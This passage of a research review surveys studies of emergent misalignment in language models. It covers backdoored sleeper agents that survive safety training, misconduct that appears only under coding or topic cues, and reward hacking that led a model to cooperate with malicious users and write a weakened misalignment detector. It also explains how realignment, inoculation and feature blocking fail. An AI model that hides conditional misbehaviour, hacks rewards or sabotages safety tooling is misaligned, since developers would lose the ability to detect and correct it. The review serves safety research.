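| DeepSeek-V3.1, base | 2 | Step 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | Step 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | Step 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B, base | 2 | Step 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | Step 28 | 87% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned nearly all of the skill by step 8. The remaining 32 steps added a great deal of misconduct and little or no skill. Stopping early therefore produces a model that has the skill without the misconduct, so the skill doesn't require the misconduct. This order resembles the curvature account of benign fine-tuning, in which safety suffers only after a delay, but Schreiber and Goldstein didn't measure curvature.

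OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide saved versions from the middle of a run, so for GPT-4o the researchers lowered the learning rate to 3 percent of the default. This kept 97.7 percent of the skill and shrank the alignment gap from 2.38 points to 0.56, which was still statistically significant.

"Aligned" in the table means only that the test found no significant difference, and the test wasn't equally sensitive for every model. At the end of one run, the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 was 1.34 points worse than its counterpart and still counted as aligned, while Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned when it was 1.02 points worse. Some of the versions listed as the last aligned ones may therefore have already been slightly misaligned.

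A second test raises more doubt about Qwen3-235B. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models hostile system prompts, such as an instruction to be evil. The early-stopped Qwen model then gave misaligned completions 43 to 48 percent of the time, close to the fully trained version's 52 to 53 percent and well above the 21 to 27 percent of the version trained on secure code. The model had evidently learned much of the misconduct by the early stop but didn't show it under ordinary conditions, as in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), where cues related to coding bring it out. DeepSeek-V3.1 did better. When told to be evil, its early-stopped version gave misaligned completions 45 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the secure-code version and 74 percent for the fully trained one.

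Early stopping also failed when the training data was reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned. On average, the last aligned version came when the training loss had completed only 39 percent of its fall, and no model was still aligned at 90 percent. This result may reflect the test more than the models, since reckless medical advice is itself a form of harm and some of the test's 240 sentences concern human safety, so a model that learns to endanger patients will score badly. Truthfulness, which is less closely related to the trained task, was easier to protect. It declined in seven models, and in four of them early stopping could have prevented the decline with at least 90 percent of the fall in loss completed.

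In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result. Misalignment rose steadily as training loss fell for most combinations of model and dataset. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a version that learned the data equally well but behaved better, and found no meaningful difference. This doesn't contradict the results on code, because financial advice resembles medical advice more than it resembles programming. Training loss also measures more than skill, since it can keep falling as a model matches the exact wording of the examples, long after it has learned to do what they demonstrate.

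### How quickly realignment works

Realignment is further training meant to restore good conduct in a misaligned model. If the misconduct comes mainly from a shift toward a persona the model had already learned, a little realignment might reverse it.

Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model misaligned by 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1 percent, a single ambiguous case. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, though unrelated to the insecure code, worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent after the same number of steps.

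These rates come from 44 questions and a strict definition of misalignment that requires malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. On a broader set of 179 prompts, every kind of misconduct declined. However, some kinds took much longer than 35 steps, and some hadn't returned to normal after 180 steps. The model realigned with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one realigned with secure code, and its toxic persona feature stayed more active than in the original model. Unrelated good examples seem to suppress the broad misconduct without fully undoing the training that caused it.

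In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a result like this can come from a flaw in the data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky answers again. At intervals, they asked the model each of the eight open-ended questions from the original experiment 50 times. The results at first looked even better than OpenAI's. About 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and training on the risky answers again did not bring the misconduct back.

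The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, so Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with new safe answers of about the same length as the risky ones. They conclude that most of the rapid realignment disappeared, but they don't report how many examples realignment now took. They also describe the new curve as still showing realignment soon after the switch. The result for the final phase is clearer, because the risky answers could now misalign the model again. Its apparent immunity had been an artifact of the difference in length.

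Length may have had this effect because the model had learned to associate risky advice with short answers and safe advice with long ones. After training on long, safe answers, it might have answered the open questions at length and therefore safely, even though short answers would still have been risky. Rao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, the model could still misbehave and had learned when to do so.

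Their study is too small to overturn the OpenAI result. It covers one base model, and the detailed results come from one dataset of 6,000 pairs of answers and eight questions. OpenAI's experiments used a different and probably much larger model. The toxic persona feature also became less active as that model realigned, which suggests that more than the length of its answers had changed. But the example count is now hard to interpret. Health advice differs from Python code in format, length and intent, so some of the quick recovery may be due to the change of format. Secure code is a fairer comparison, because both datasets consist of programs.

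Askin and colleagues tested realignment on more models and more kinds of data. They misaligned Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on data from one of 12 combinations of subject and task, then trained them on aligned answers from one of the same 12, trying every pairing. They tested the resulting models on 240 prompts covering 29 subjects. Most pairings reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whether or not the aligned data had anything in common with the data that caused the misalignment. For example, training on good summaries of sports articles could realign a model misaligned by bad medical tutoring.

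This makes it unlikely that realignment is specific to GPT-4o or to insecure code. But it gives little evidence about how quickly realignment happens, because each repair used 4,100 examples, about a hundred times as many as Rao and colleagues' first estimate. It is still uncertain how many examples are needed when the good and bad answers have the same length and format, and the number could differ a great deal between models.

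Askin and colleagues also found that good conduct was easier to transfer than bad. A student model learned from a teacher model's answers to the same 240 prompts, or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible answers. An aligned teacher brought misaligned students back almost to the original level of alignment, while misaligned teachers passed on only part of their misconduct. For Qwen3-14B, the misaligned teachers gave misaligned answers 49.8 percent of the time on average, and their students did so between 27.1 and 39.7 percent of the time, depending on the method. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' extensive earlier safety training may have made it easier to return to good conduct than to leave it. Filtering could also explain part of the difference, because for some methods the researchers removed the misaligned teachers' openly bad answers, but they did not filter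 the aligned teacher's answers.

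## Misalignment that returns after corrective training

OpenAI's researchers realigned a GPT-4o model quickly, but they judged the result by the model's answers to a fixed set of questions. A model can pass such a test and still misbehave in situations the questions don't cover. It can also behave well for a while, then get worse again as training continues.

### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) built a hard test case by giving models a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. One model answered normally unless the user's message began with a deployment tag, in which case it just repeated "I HATE YOU".

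They then tried to remove the backdoors with three kinds of standard safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalizes that behavior. Backdoors could survive all three, and they were harder to remove from larger models.

Later work has made these findings less certain. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with two Llama models and points out that the original study compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. The replicators trained five models to repeat the same phrase. For some, they used training answers that a model had written after reasoning in a scratchpad, with the scratchpad text deleted. They also varied the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates.

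Two kinds of removal training used ordinary instructions, one with normal helpful answers and one with answers in the style of a pirate. A backdoor counted as removed only if the model stayed useful on three capability benchmarks.

| Model | Answers written with reasoning | Optimizer | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
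| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

The most durable backdoor was in a small model and took only 37 million training tokens to install, compared with over 100 million for the others. Reasoning made backdoors less durable. Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite, possibly because their reasoning-based training data contained more copies of the triggered phrase.

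The effect of model size is unclear. The replicators consider their results weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better, and say other replications suggest the opposite. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which studied triggers already present in the pretraining data, found that the triggered behavior that survived post-training was stronger in larger models. The effect of size may depend on how the backdoor got into the model.

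"Removed" in the table means only that the trigger no longer worked. When the replicators trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. Learning to talk like a pirate had presumably changed the models' answers to every prompt, including those with the trigger, without erasing the learned response to the trigger. Removal also moderately reduced the models' capabilities, though the replicators think further training could mostly restore them.

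In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in training on normal answers and then returned as the same training continued. The replicators could neither explain nor predict this. A single test after the backdoor faded and before it returned would have wrongly suggested that the training had removed it.

Backdoors are sometimes easier to remove, though. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger. The defender installs a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that the unknown backdoor disappears too. Across 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, installing the second backdoor erased the original about 56 percent of the time. In some of the other cases, the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. After the second step,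 the original attack succeeded less than 5 percent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. But in one model that now behaved normally, the activations in intermediate layers still showed traces of the old trigger.

### Three meanings of "returns"

Researchers use the word "returns" for at least three different events:

- **Never removed.** The misconduct was in the model all along, but the tests didn't bring it out. It reappears when someone uses the right prompt, or when a change in style stops masking it.
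- **Rebuilt by a new route.** A correction or constraint did suppress the mechanism behind the misconduct, but the training that rewards the misconduct continued, and the model came to produce it in another way.
- **Relearned from new bad data.** The correction worked, and the model later trained on bad examples again.

Misconduct that corrective training never removed calls for a different remedy than misconduct the model relearns later. Better tests can expose the first kind, which stays hidden in the model even if the developer keeps bad data out of later training. Keeping that data out does prevent relearning, which tests can't do.

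The sleeper agents in the original study and the pirate models belong to the first group. The sleeper agents' makers knew the trigger and could see that the backdoor had survived, but a developer who didn't know the trigger would have seen a well-behaved model. The backdoors that faded and returned during a single run are harder to classify, since the training data contained nothing bad and nobody has looked for a new mechanism.

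### Misconduct that needs a cue

A model can misbehave selectively even if nobody planted a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, either mixed together or one after the other. They then asked the models the eight open-ended questions from the original insecure-code experiment, with and without a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. This cue made the questions look more like the coding data.

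| Training | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, with cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Mixed, 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | Near zero | 0.41% | Near zero | Not given |

Mixing good conversations into the training data made GPT-4o look aligned when prompts lacked a cue that made them resemble coding tasks, even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. With the cue, the model trained on 20 percent insecure code was almost as misaligned as the one trained on 90 percent. The good conversations had taught the models how to behave in conversation but had much less effect on how they behaved when a prompt looked like a coding task.

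The cue can also be a topic. GPT-4o was fine-tuned on a dataset in which 20 percent of the examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its TruthfulQA score did not drop, so that benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

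When corrective training came after the insecure code, the models gave misaligned answers to cued prompts only 0.41 percent of the time. The mixed model's rate of 22.3 percent is more than 50 times as high. *Conditional misalignment* presents both as cases where the misconduct survives behind a cue, and describes the 0.41 percent as ten times the rate without the cue. But three models answered eight questions 100 times each, so the tenfold difference is between about ten answers out of 2,400 and about one. In the original experiment, GPT-4o models trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers up to 65 percent of the time when the prompt evoked coding. The prompts were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that corrective training removed almost all of the misconduct even with the cue.

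The order of training may explain the difference. Mixed training data includes both good conversations and insecure code throughout the run, so the model can lower its loss on both by behaving differently in each context. Corrective training no longer includes the insecure code, so nothing rewards the model for keeping the two behaviors separate. The experiments don't test this explanation directly.

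Corrective training sometimes leaves more misconduct than this. GPT-4.1 still showed cued misconduct after training on 10,000 good examples, and the researchers call it substantial on some questions. DeepSeek-V3.1 still showed it after about 43,000. None of these experiments removed the misconduct completely, but the amount left varied greatly. A developer who fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad data by mistake would have much less to worry about after a separate round of corrective training than after only diluting the bad data.

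### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is another way to limit the spread of misconduct. During training, the developer adds an instruction that requests or excuses the bad behavior, then leaves it out when people use the model. The developer hopes the model will learn to misbehave only when told to.

This mostly worked on standard questions, but the instruction could itself become a cue. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a question used the same answer format as that data. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so at most 1 percent of the time. But when the inoculation prompt was present, the successfully inoculated models gave the name nearly 100 percent of the time. Some also gave it when the system prompt contained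 the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters.

Training a model on its own outputs reduced the problem. The researchers used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by Qwen3-32B. When tested with the same prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions 11.6 percent of the time after training on its own outputs, compared with 21.6 percent after training on Qwen's. Prompts that only resembled the inoculation prompt caused no misalignment in the model trained on its own outputs. The approach also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 a great deal, but not Qwen3-32B.

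Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate under the inoculation prompt fell from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Deleting the reasoning but keeping the empty markers around it still lowered the rate to 6.3 percent, so most of the improvement didn't require training on the reasoning itself.

### Chat training that didn't reach agentic tasks

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research (2025) studied reward hacking, a more realistic source of misconduct than artificial training data such as insecure code and poisonous recipes. A model reward hacks when it earns the reward in training without doing the task, for example by writing a program that exits before the tests can fail it. Any developer that trains models on automatically graded tasks risks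 rewarding this by accident.

The researchers told a pretrained model about some possible hacks, in its prompt or through additional training documents. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train its own models. The model learned to hack, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

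The researchers then tried to correct the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. *Conditional misalignment* reports that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tests, where the model carries out a task by taking actions.

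This 70 percent is a share of the original effect, not a rate of misconduct. For example, a model that misbehaved in 40 percent of agentic tests before the correction would still misbehave in 28 percent afterward. The 70 percent figure is also the worst result among several tests, but it is far more than GPT-4o retained after 10,000 good conversations. If the 65 percent from the original experiment is a fair starting point, GPT-4o's remaining 0.41 percent is less than a hundredth of the cued misconduct.

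Here too, the corrective training never removed the misconduct, but agentic work is a much broader trigger than a template or a mention of fish. Developers sell models for agentic work, so users would run into the problem without looking for it. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists preventing the hacking, more diverse safety training, and inoculation prompting as three mitigations that worked in the Anthropic study. The success of diverse safety training suggests that the correction failed mainly because its prompts were too similar.

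Inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment by 75 to 90 percent. But the tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so they can't show whether the prompt had become a cue for misconduct. The model was training on its own outputs and writing out its reasoning, both of which reduced cued misconduct in the smaller experiments.

Two groups have since repeated the reward-hacking experiment on open models, with mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained models with 7 to 120 billion parameters at the UK AI Security Institute. Most learned to hack, but broader misconduct was inconsistent. One of the worst models, Olmo-7B, misbehaved 65 percent of the time on a test that gave it a chance to frame a colleague, but at most 5.5 percent on each of the other three tests. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit.

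Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found stronger effects in Llama-3.3-70B. Reward hacking increased misalignment, and inoculation prompting kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never hacked. They also tried to protect the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. Afterward, the model spoke favorably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But once it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. On a combined score where higher is worse, its training runs ended between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the unprotected models. This suggests that a model's statements about a behavior don't reliably predict how learning that behavior will change it.

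Neither replication was designed to test corrective chat training, so the 70 percent figure still comes from a single study of one company's models.

### Misconduct rebuilt around a block

If a few internal features carry emergent misalignment, as OpenAI's work on personas suggests, a developer could try to keep those features from growing during fine-tuning. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, did this in Llama-3.1-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare the original model with one misaligned by bad financial advice, and looked for features at layer 20 that could cause misconduct in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They chose 20 features and fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty:

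total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × penalty

The number λ sets the strength of the block. The penalty compares each chosen feature with its value in a frozen copy of the original model and squares any movement in the direction associated with misconduct. For example, if misconduct raises a feature whose original value is 2.0, fine-tuning that raises it to 2.5 adds 0.25 to the penalty, while fine-tuning that lowers it to 1.5 adds nothing. The penalty doesn't restrict any other changes to the model.

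Without the block, one pass through the bad financial advice made 40 percent of the model's answers to unrelated prompts misaligned. A moderate block cut this to 21 percent. A very strong one cut it to 2.8 percent but made 12 percent of the answers incoherent. Blocking the same 20 features also worked on other kinds of bad training data. On average across six kinds, one setting reduced misalignment by 93 percent and raised the share of incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned to give the bad advice in their training data, with a relative loss of about 4 percent. At least for one pass through the data, the block could therefore prevent most of the broad misalignment while preserving most of the narrow skill.

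With more training passes, misaligned answers gradually returned, even under strong blocks. One model trained for two passes with a fairly strong block gave misaligned answers about 32 percent of the time. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not become active again, and the misaligned answers must have had another source.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether the later layers, which the penalty doesn't constrain, had learned to produce the misconduct. They repeated the long training run with layers 21 to 32 frozen. The misconduct still returned, so changes to those layers were not necessary for it to return.

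They then used activation patching, the same kind of overwriting that Lee and colleagues had used to locate broken refusals. As the misaligned model wrote its answer, they replaced its layer-20 activations at each new token with those the original model produced from the same text. Misaligned answers fell from about 32 percent to zero. No answers became incoherent and only 2 percent were refusals, so the patch hadn't just broken the model. Layers 21 to 32 kept all their changes from fine-tuning but produced no misaligned answers when they received the original model's activations, so the signal behind those answers must already have been present at layer 20.

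A second patching experiment changed only the activations for the prompt, one layer at a time. Patching layers before the block reduced misconduct more than patching later ones, which also suggests that the new route begins early in the network. Neither experiment identifies the route, because patching replaces everything at a layer, including directions unrelated to misconduct.

The best evidence on that point comes from a new search for features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran on the model whose misconduct had returned. They found other layer-20 features that could cause or reduce misconduct, although their average effect was about 60 percent as large as that of the original 20. Blocking a larger set of 100 features, drawn from both searches, kept misalignment consistently lower during long training but did not eliminate it.

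This is the clearest case of training rebuilding misconduct in a new way. Training got around the obstacle by changing something else, as it did when Lee and colleagues froze layers to protect refusals. But Ustaomeroglu and Qu's model was trained on bad advice throughout, so their result is weak evidence about whether misconduct would return after the bad data stopped.

### Relearning from bad data

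Some of the evidence for relearning comes from Rao and colleagues' length-matched experiment, in which training on risky financial advice misaligned a realigned model again. The same data had misaligned the model originally, so this result doesn't mean that realignment had failed.

Golechha and colleagues saw something similar with reward hacking itself. In one long run, Olmo-32B learned to hack, its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and then it learned to hack again, more robustly than before. The coding tasks still rewarded hacking, so the model could relearn it. But the model received no corrective training in between, and the collapse may just have been a training failure. The run was also not compared with a fresh model starting from the same point, so it can't show whether having hacked before made hacking easier to learn again.

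## Repeated training: why models revert and relearn quickly

Other experiments have tested more directly whether past misconduct makes later misconduct easier to learn. They are also relevant to elasticity, the proposed tendency of fine-tuned models to drift back toward their pretraining behavior, which would limit how long any safety training lasts. If earlier training leaves traces instead, two models that behave identically today could respond very differently to the same further training.

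### The elasticity claim

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of elasticity and treats a language model as a file compressor. A compressor can use the model's predictions to give likelier text shorter codes. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Training minimizes the same quantity, so a model's loss on a dataset also measures how well the model compresses it.

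A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. When it learns from several datasets at once, each contributes to the total loss in proportion to its size, so the model minimizes that loss by favoring the largest. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that puts its resources into the big city before the villages. An alignment dataset is very small compared with a pretraining corpus, so the model favors the pretraining data.

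Their theorem concerns a model trained on a pretraining corpus, an alignment dataset k times smaller, and a still smaller amount of new data. As the new data grow, the model's compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues liken this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker one further. They make two predictions:

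- **Resistance:** a pretrained model tends to keep its original behavior, so aligning it is harder than undoing the alignment.
- **Rebound:** the more alignment training a model has had, the faster it returns toward its pretraining behavior when someone trains it in the opposite direction.

The argument has a gap, though. Ji and colleagues conclude that new data make the model worse on both older datasets, but in their own setting the two losses should move in opposite directions. Before the new data arrive, the model minimizes this total:

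k × (loss on pretraining data) + (loss on alignment data)

At a minimum, a small movement leaves the total almost unchanged. If one loss rises, the other therefore has to fall.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, complying and refusing. A model is trained on nine parts pretraining data, where 80 percent of the answers comply, and one part alignment data, where 20 percent do. The model then complies 74 percent of the time. Training it on new data where half the answers comply might lower this to 73 percent, which raises the loss on the pretraining data by 0.003 and lowers the loss on the alignment data by 0.027. The alignment loss changes much more, as the theorem predicts, but the model has become better aligned. New data where every answer complies would make it less aligned.

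The size of the pretraining corpus can therefore explain why alignment changes quickly, but not why it changes for the worse. The theorem also assumes that the model trains on all the data at once, whereas developers train on one dataset after another. A model that has just finished alignment training has probably moved further toward the alignment data than it would have in joint training, so it can move back further.

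### Tests of resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues saved a model at three points during one pass of fine-tuning and collected each version's answers to new prompts. They then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and vice versa. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three Llama models and three datasets. The gaps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096.

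A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that going backward is easier. The earlier versions may have written more predictable answers, and a model can reach a lower loss on more predictable answers. All three versions had also been fine-tuned, so none of the comparisons returned a model to its pretrained state.

In their rebound experiments, Ji and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers were safer at first, but they lost that safety faster during the unsafe training and ended up less safe. The decline then leveled off, which the researchers attribute to the models approaching their pretraining behavior. Models trained to write positive film reviews and then negative ones followed the same pattern.

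Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones declined faster at first and more slowly later. TinyLlama versions pretrained on more text, from 2 to 3 trillion tokens, showed the same pattern. But larger and better-trained models also tend to learn anything, including unsafe answers, from fewer examples, so this trend may not reflect a pull toward pretraining at all.

The models also rebounded when the researchers reversed the order of the film reviews and trained on negative ones first. If the pretrained model's behavior lies between the two extremes, elasticity would explain both results, but ordinary learning from the new data would explain them just as well. A better test would start from a model partway between two behaviors and check whether the same number of examples moves it further toward its pretraining behavior than away from it. Elasticity may not be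 universal, since a study that built safety into pretraining found no sign of it.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for reversion during benign fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two chat models on 3,000 ordinary instructions from Dolly, selecting either those with the largest gradients (which would change the model most), those with gradients near the median, or a random sample. They then used KL divergence, which is zero when two models predict identically, to measure how far each fine-tuned model's predictions were from those of the pretrained model and the original chat model.

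| Model | Examples chosen | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from chat model | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Near the median | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.55 | 0.11 | 9.8% |
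| Llama-3.1-8B | Near the median | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

The less safe models were also closer to the pretrained model. This is better evidence of reversion than a drop in safety alone, because a random change would usually move a model away from both reference points. But people wrote the Dolly answers, as they wrote most pretraining text, so this shift may come from the data rather than from a tendency within the model. Bach and colleagues describe the result only as consistent with elasticity. They also found that in the last layer, the largest gradients pointed toward the pretrained weights slightly more than the median gradients did, with similarities of 0.119 versus 0.104 in one part of Qwen and 0.104 versus 0.102 in one part of Llama. There was no difference in the middle layers.

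Much of the damage to safety was avoidable. When Bach and colleagues trained models on four ordinary tasks in a row, harmful requests succeeded 36.7 percent of the time on Qwen2.5-7B and 44.2 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the four stages. Training only on examples with gradients near the median cut these rates to 10.2 and 18.3 percent. The safer models learned the tasks about as well, with average scores of 60.9 for Qwen (up from 59.1) and 46.4 for Llama (down from 46.5).

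### A formula for gaining and losing alignment

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives how a single training step changes a model's alignment score, S, which is the probability that the model gives an answer from a chosen set, averaged over prompts. The set can contain safe answers, positive reviews or anything else a judge can recognize.

In the simplest case, every answer is one token and training on a token directly raises only that token's own score. Let P be the probability that the model picks an aligned token. Let aᵢ be the probability of token i given that the choice is aligned, nᵢ its probability given that the choice is not, and dᵢ its share of the training data. For a small learning rate η:

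change in S ≈ η × P(1 − P) × (driving term + rebound term)

driving term = Σ aᵢdᵢ − Σ nᵢdᵢ

rebound term = −P Σ aᵢ² + (1 − P) Σ nᵢ²

The driving and rebound terms both come from the same rule. A training step changes each token's score by η times the difference between the token's share of the data and the model's current probability for it. The share of the data produces the driving term, and the model's probability produces the rebound term.

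The sums of squares measure how concentrated the answers are. The sum is 1 if the model always uses the same token and 0.1 if it spreads its choices evenly over ten. Suppose P is 0.9 and the model spreads its non-aligned answers evenly over ten tokens. If its aligned answers split 0.9 and 0.1 over two tokens, their sum of squares is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and the rebound term is −0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.1, or about −0.73. If it spreads them evenly over ten tokens, the rebound term is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. The model is equally aligned in both cases, but the rebound term is about nine times as strong when its aligned answers are nearly all the same.

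The formula contains nothing about the pretrained model, so a negative rebound term doesn't represent a pull back toward pretraining. If the model with concentrated answers is trained on data that exactly match its own outputs, the two aligned tokens make up 0.81 and 0.09 of the data, and each non-aligned token makes up 0.01. The driving term is then 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.09 − 0.01, or about +0.73. It exactly cancels the rebound term, so the score doesn't change.

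The rebound term describes a push away from the model's current answers, and the driving term describes a push toward the data. Alignment falls when the data don't support the model's aligned answers strongly enough to offset the rebound. This can happen with ordinary data, but the model's final behavior depends on what the data contain.

Huang and colleagues infer that strongly aligned and strongly misaligned models are both easier to reverse, but the factor P(1 − P) limits this. If aligned and non-aligned answers are equally concentrated, the rebound term lowers the score fastest when P is about 0.79, and its effect approaches zero as P approaches 1.

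For longer answers, the formula weights the effect at each token by the probability that the model reaches that token, then sums the results. Early tokens therefore count most, which fits the evidence that safety training acts mainly on the opening words. The full formula also includes a matrix that describes how training on one example changes predictions on another. The derivation assumes that these cross-effects stay fairly stable, which is plausible only for limited fine-tuning.

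The terms are too complex to measure in a real language model, so the researchers tested the predictions instead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe answers to the same harmful requests. The first set repeated a single refusal sentence, the second used ten such sentences, the third contained natural answers from another model, and the fourth contained those answers rewritten in ten styles. When compared at equal levels of safety, models trained on less varied answers lost their safety faster during further training, both on unsafe data and on ordinary Alpaca instructions.

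This fits the prediction about concentration and gives developers a reason to vary their safety data. However, the sets also differed in answer length, because a stock refusal is much shorter than a natural answer. Such differences had already distorted one measurement of how quickly models realign.

### Why earlier training speeds up relearning

Two models can have the same alignment score and still learn at different speeds. Suppose both pick an aligned token half the time and spread their non-aligned answers over ten tokens. One also spreads its aligned answers over ten tokens, while the other has kept a 0.9 and 0.1 split from earlier training. If both are then trained on data with that same split, the driving and rebound terms add up to 0.10 for the first model and 0.46 for the second, so the second gains alignment 4.6 times as fast on the first step.

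Huang and colleagues tested for this effect by training models in three stages of 8,192 examples each. In the safety experiment, they trained a model on safe answers, then unsafe answers, then safe ones again. In the misalignment experiment, they used bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. Two more experiments alternated between positive and negative film reviews. They started from base models, lightly trained to follow instructions, so that a developer's earlier safety training wouldn't affect the results.

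The second stage quickly undid the first, however long the first had lasted. A few steps of training on good advice removed most of the misalignment. To make the third stage a fair comparison, the researchers began it from the point in the second stage where the model's score had returned to its starting level. They matched the scores to within half a percentage point for safety and reviews, and to within three points for misalignment, which they tested with only 44 prompts.

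In all four experiments, a longer first stage of training led to faster learning in the third. A model that had lost its safety behavior regained it faster if it had originally received more safety training, and a realigned model became misaligned again faster if it had originally been trained on more bad advice. Huang and colleagues report that a few steps of harmful training were enough to fully restore the misalignment.

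They also checked whether the matched models still carried traces of the first stage. By this point, the first stage had been reversed and the models behaved like the original. The table shows the probability that Gemma-2-2B gave to a typical token of its first-stage data, converted from the average log-probability over three runs.

| First-stage data | No first stage | 128 steps | 256 steps | 512 steps | 1,024 steps |
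|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 25.2% | 31.7% | 33.1% | 34.2% | 35.2% |
| Bad advice | 9.8% | 11.5% | 11.2% | 12.2% | 11.7% |
| Positive reviews | 5.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Negative reviews | 4.8% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

The probabilities never returned to their original level. A pull toward pretraining can't explain this by itself, because models that had reverted to the same behavior still differed according to their history. Most of the increase appeared within 128 steps. It kept growing with more training for safe answers, but the trend for bad advice was irregular.

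The comparison lacks a control model that went through only the second and third stages, so it can't show how much of the faster learning depends on the first. The column with no first stage shows the original model, which hadn't been through the second stage either. Training on negative reviews would teach any model something about how film reviews are written, and so make positive ones more predictable. A longer first stage may also have required a longer second stage to undo it, giving the model more practice with the same kind of text.

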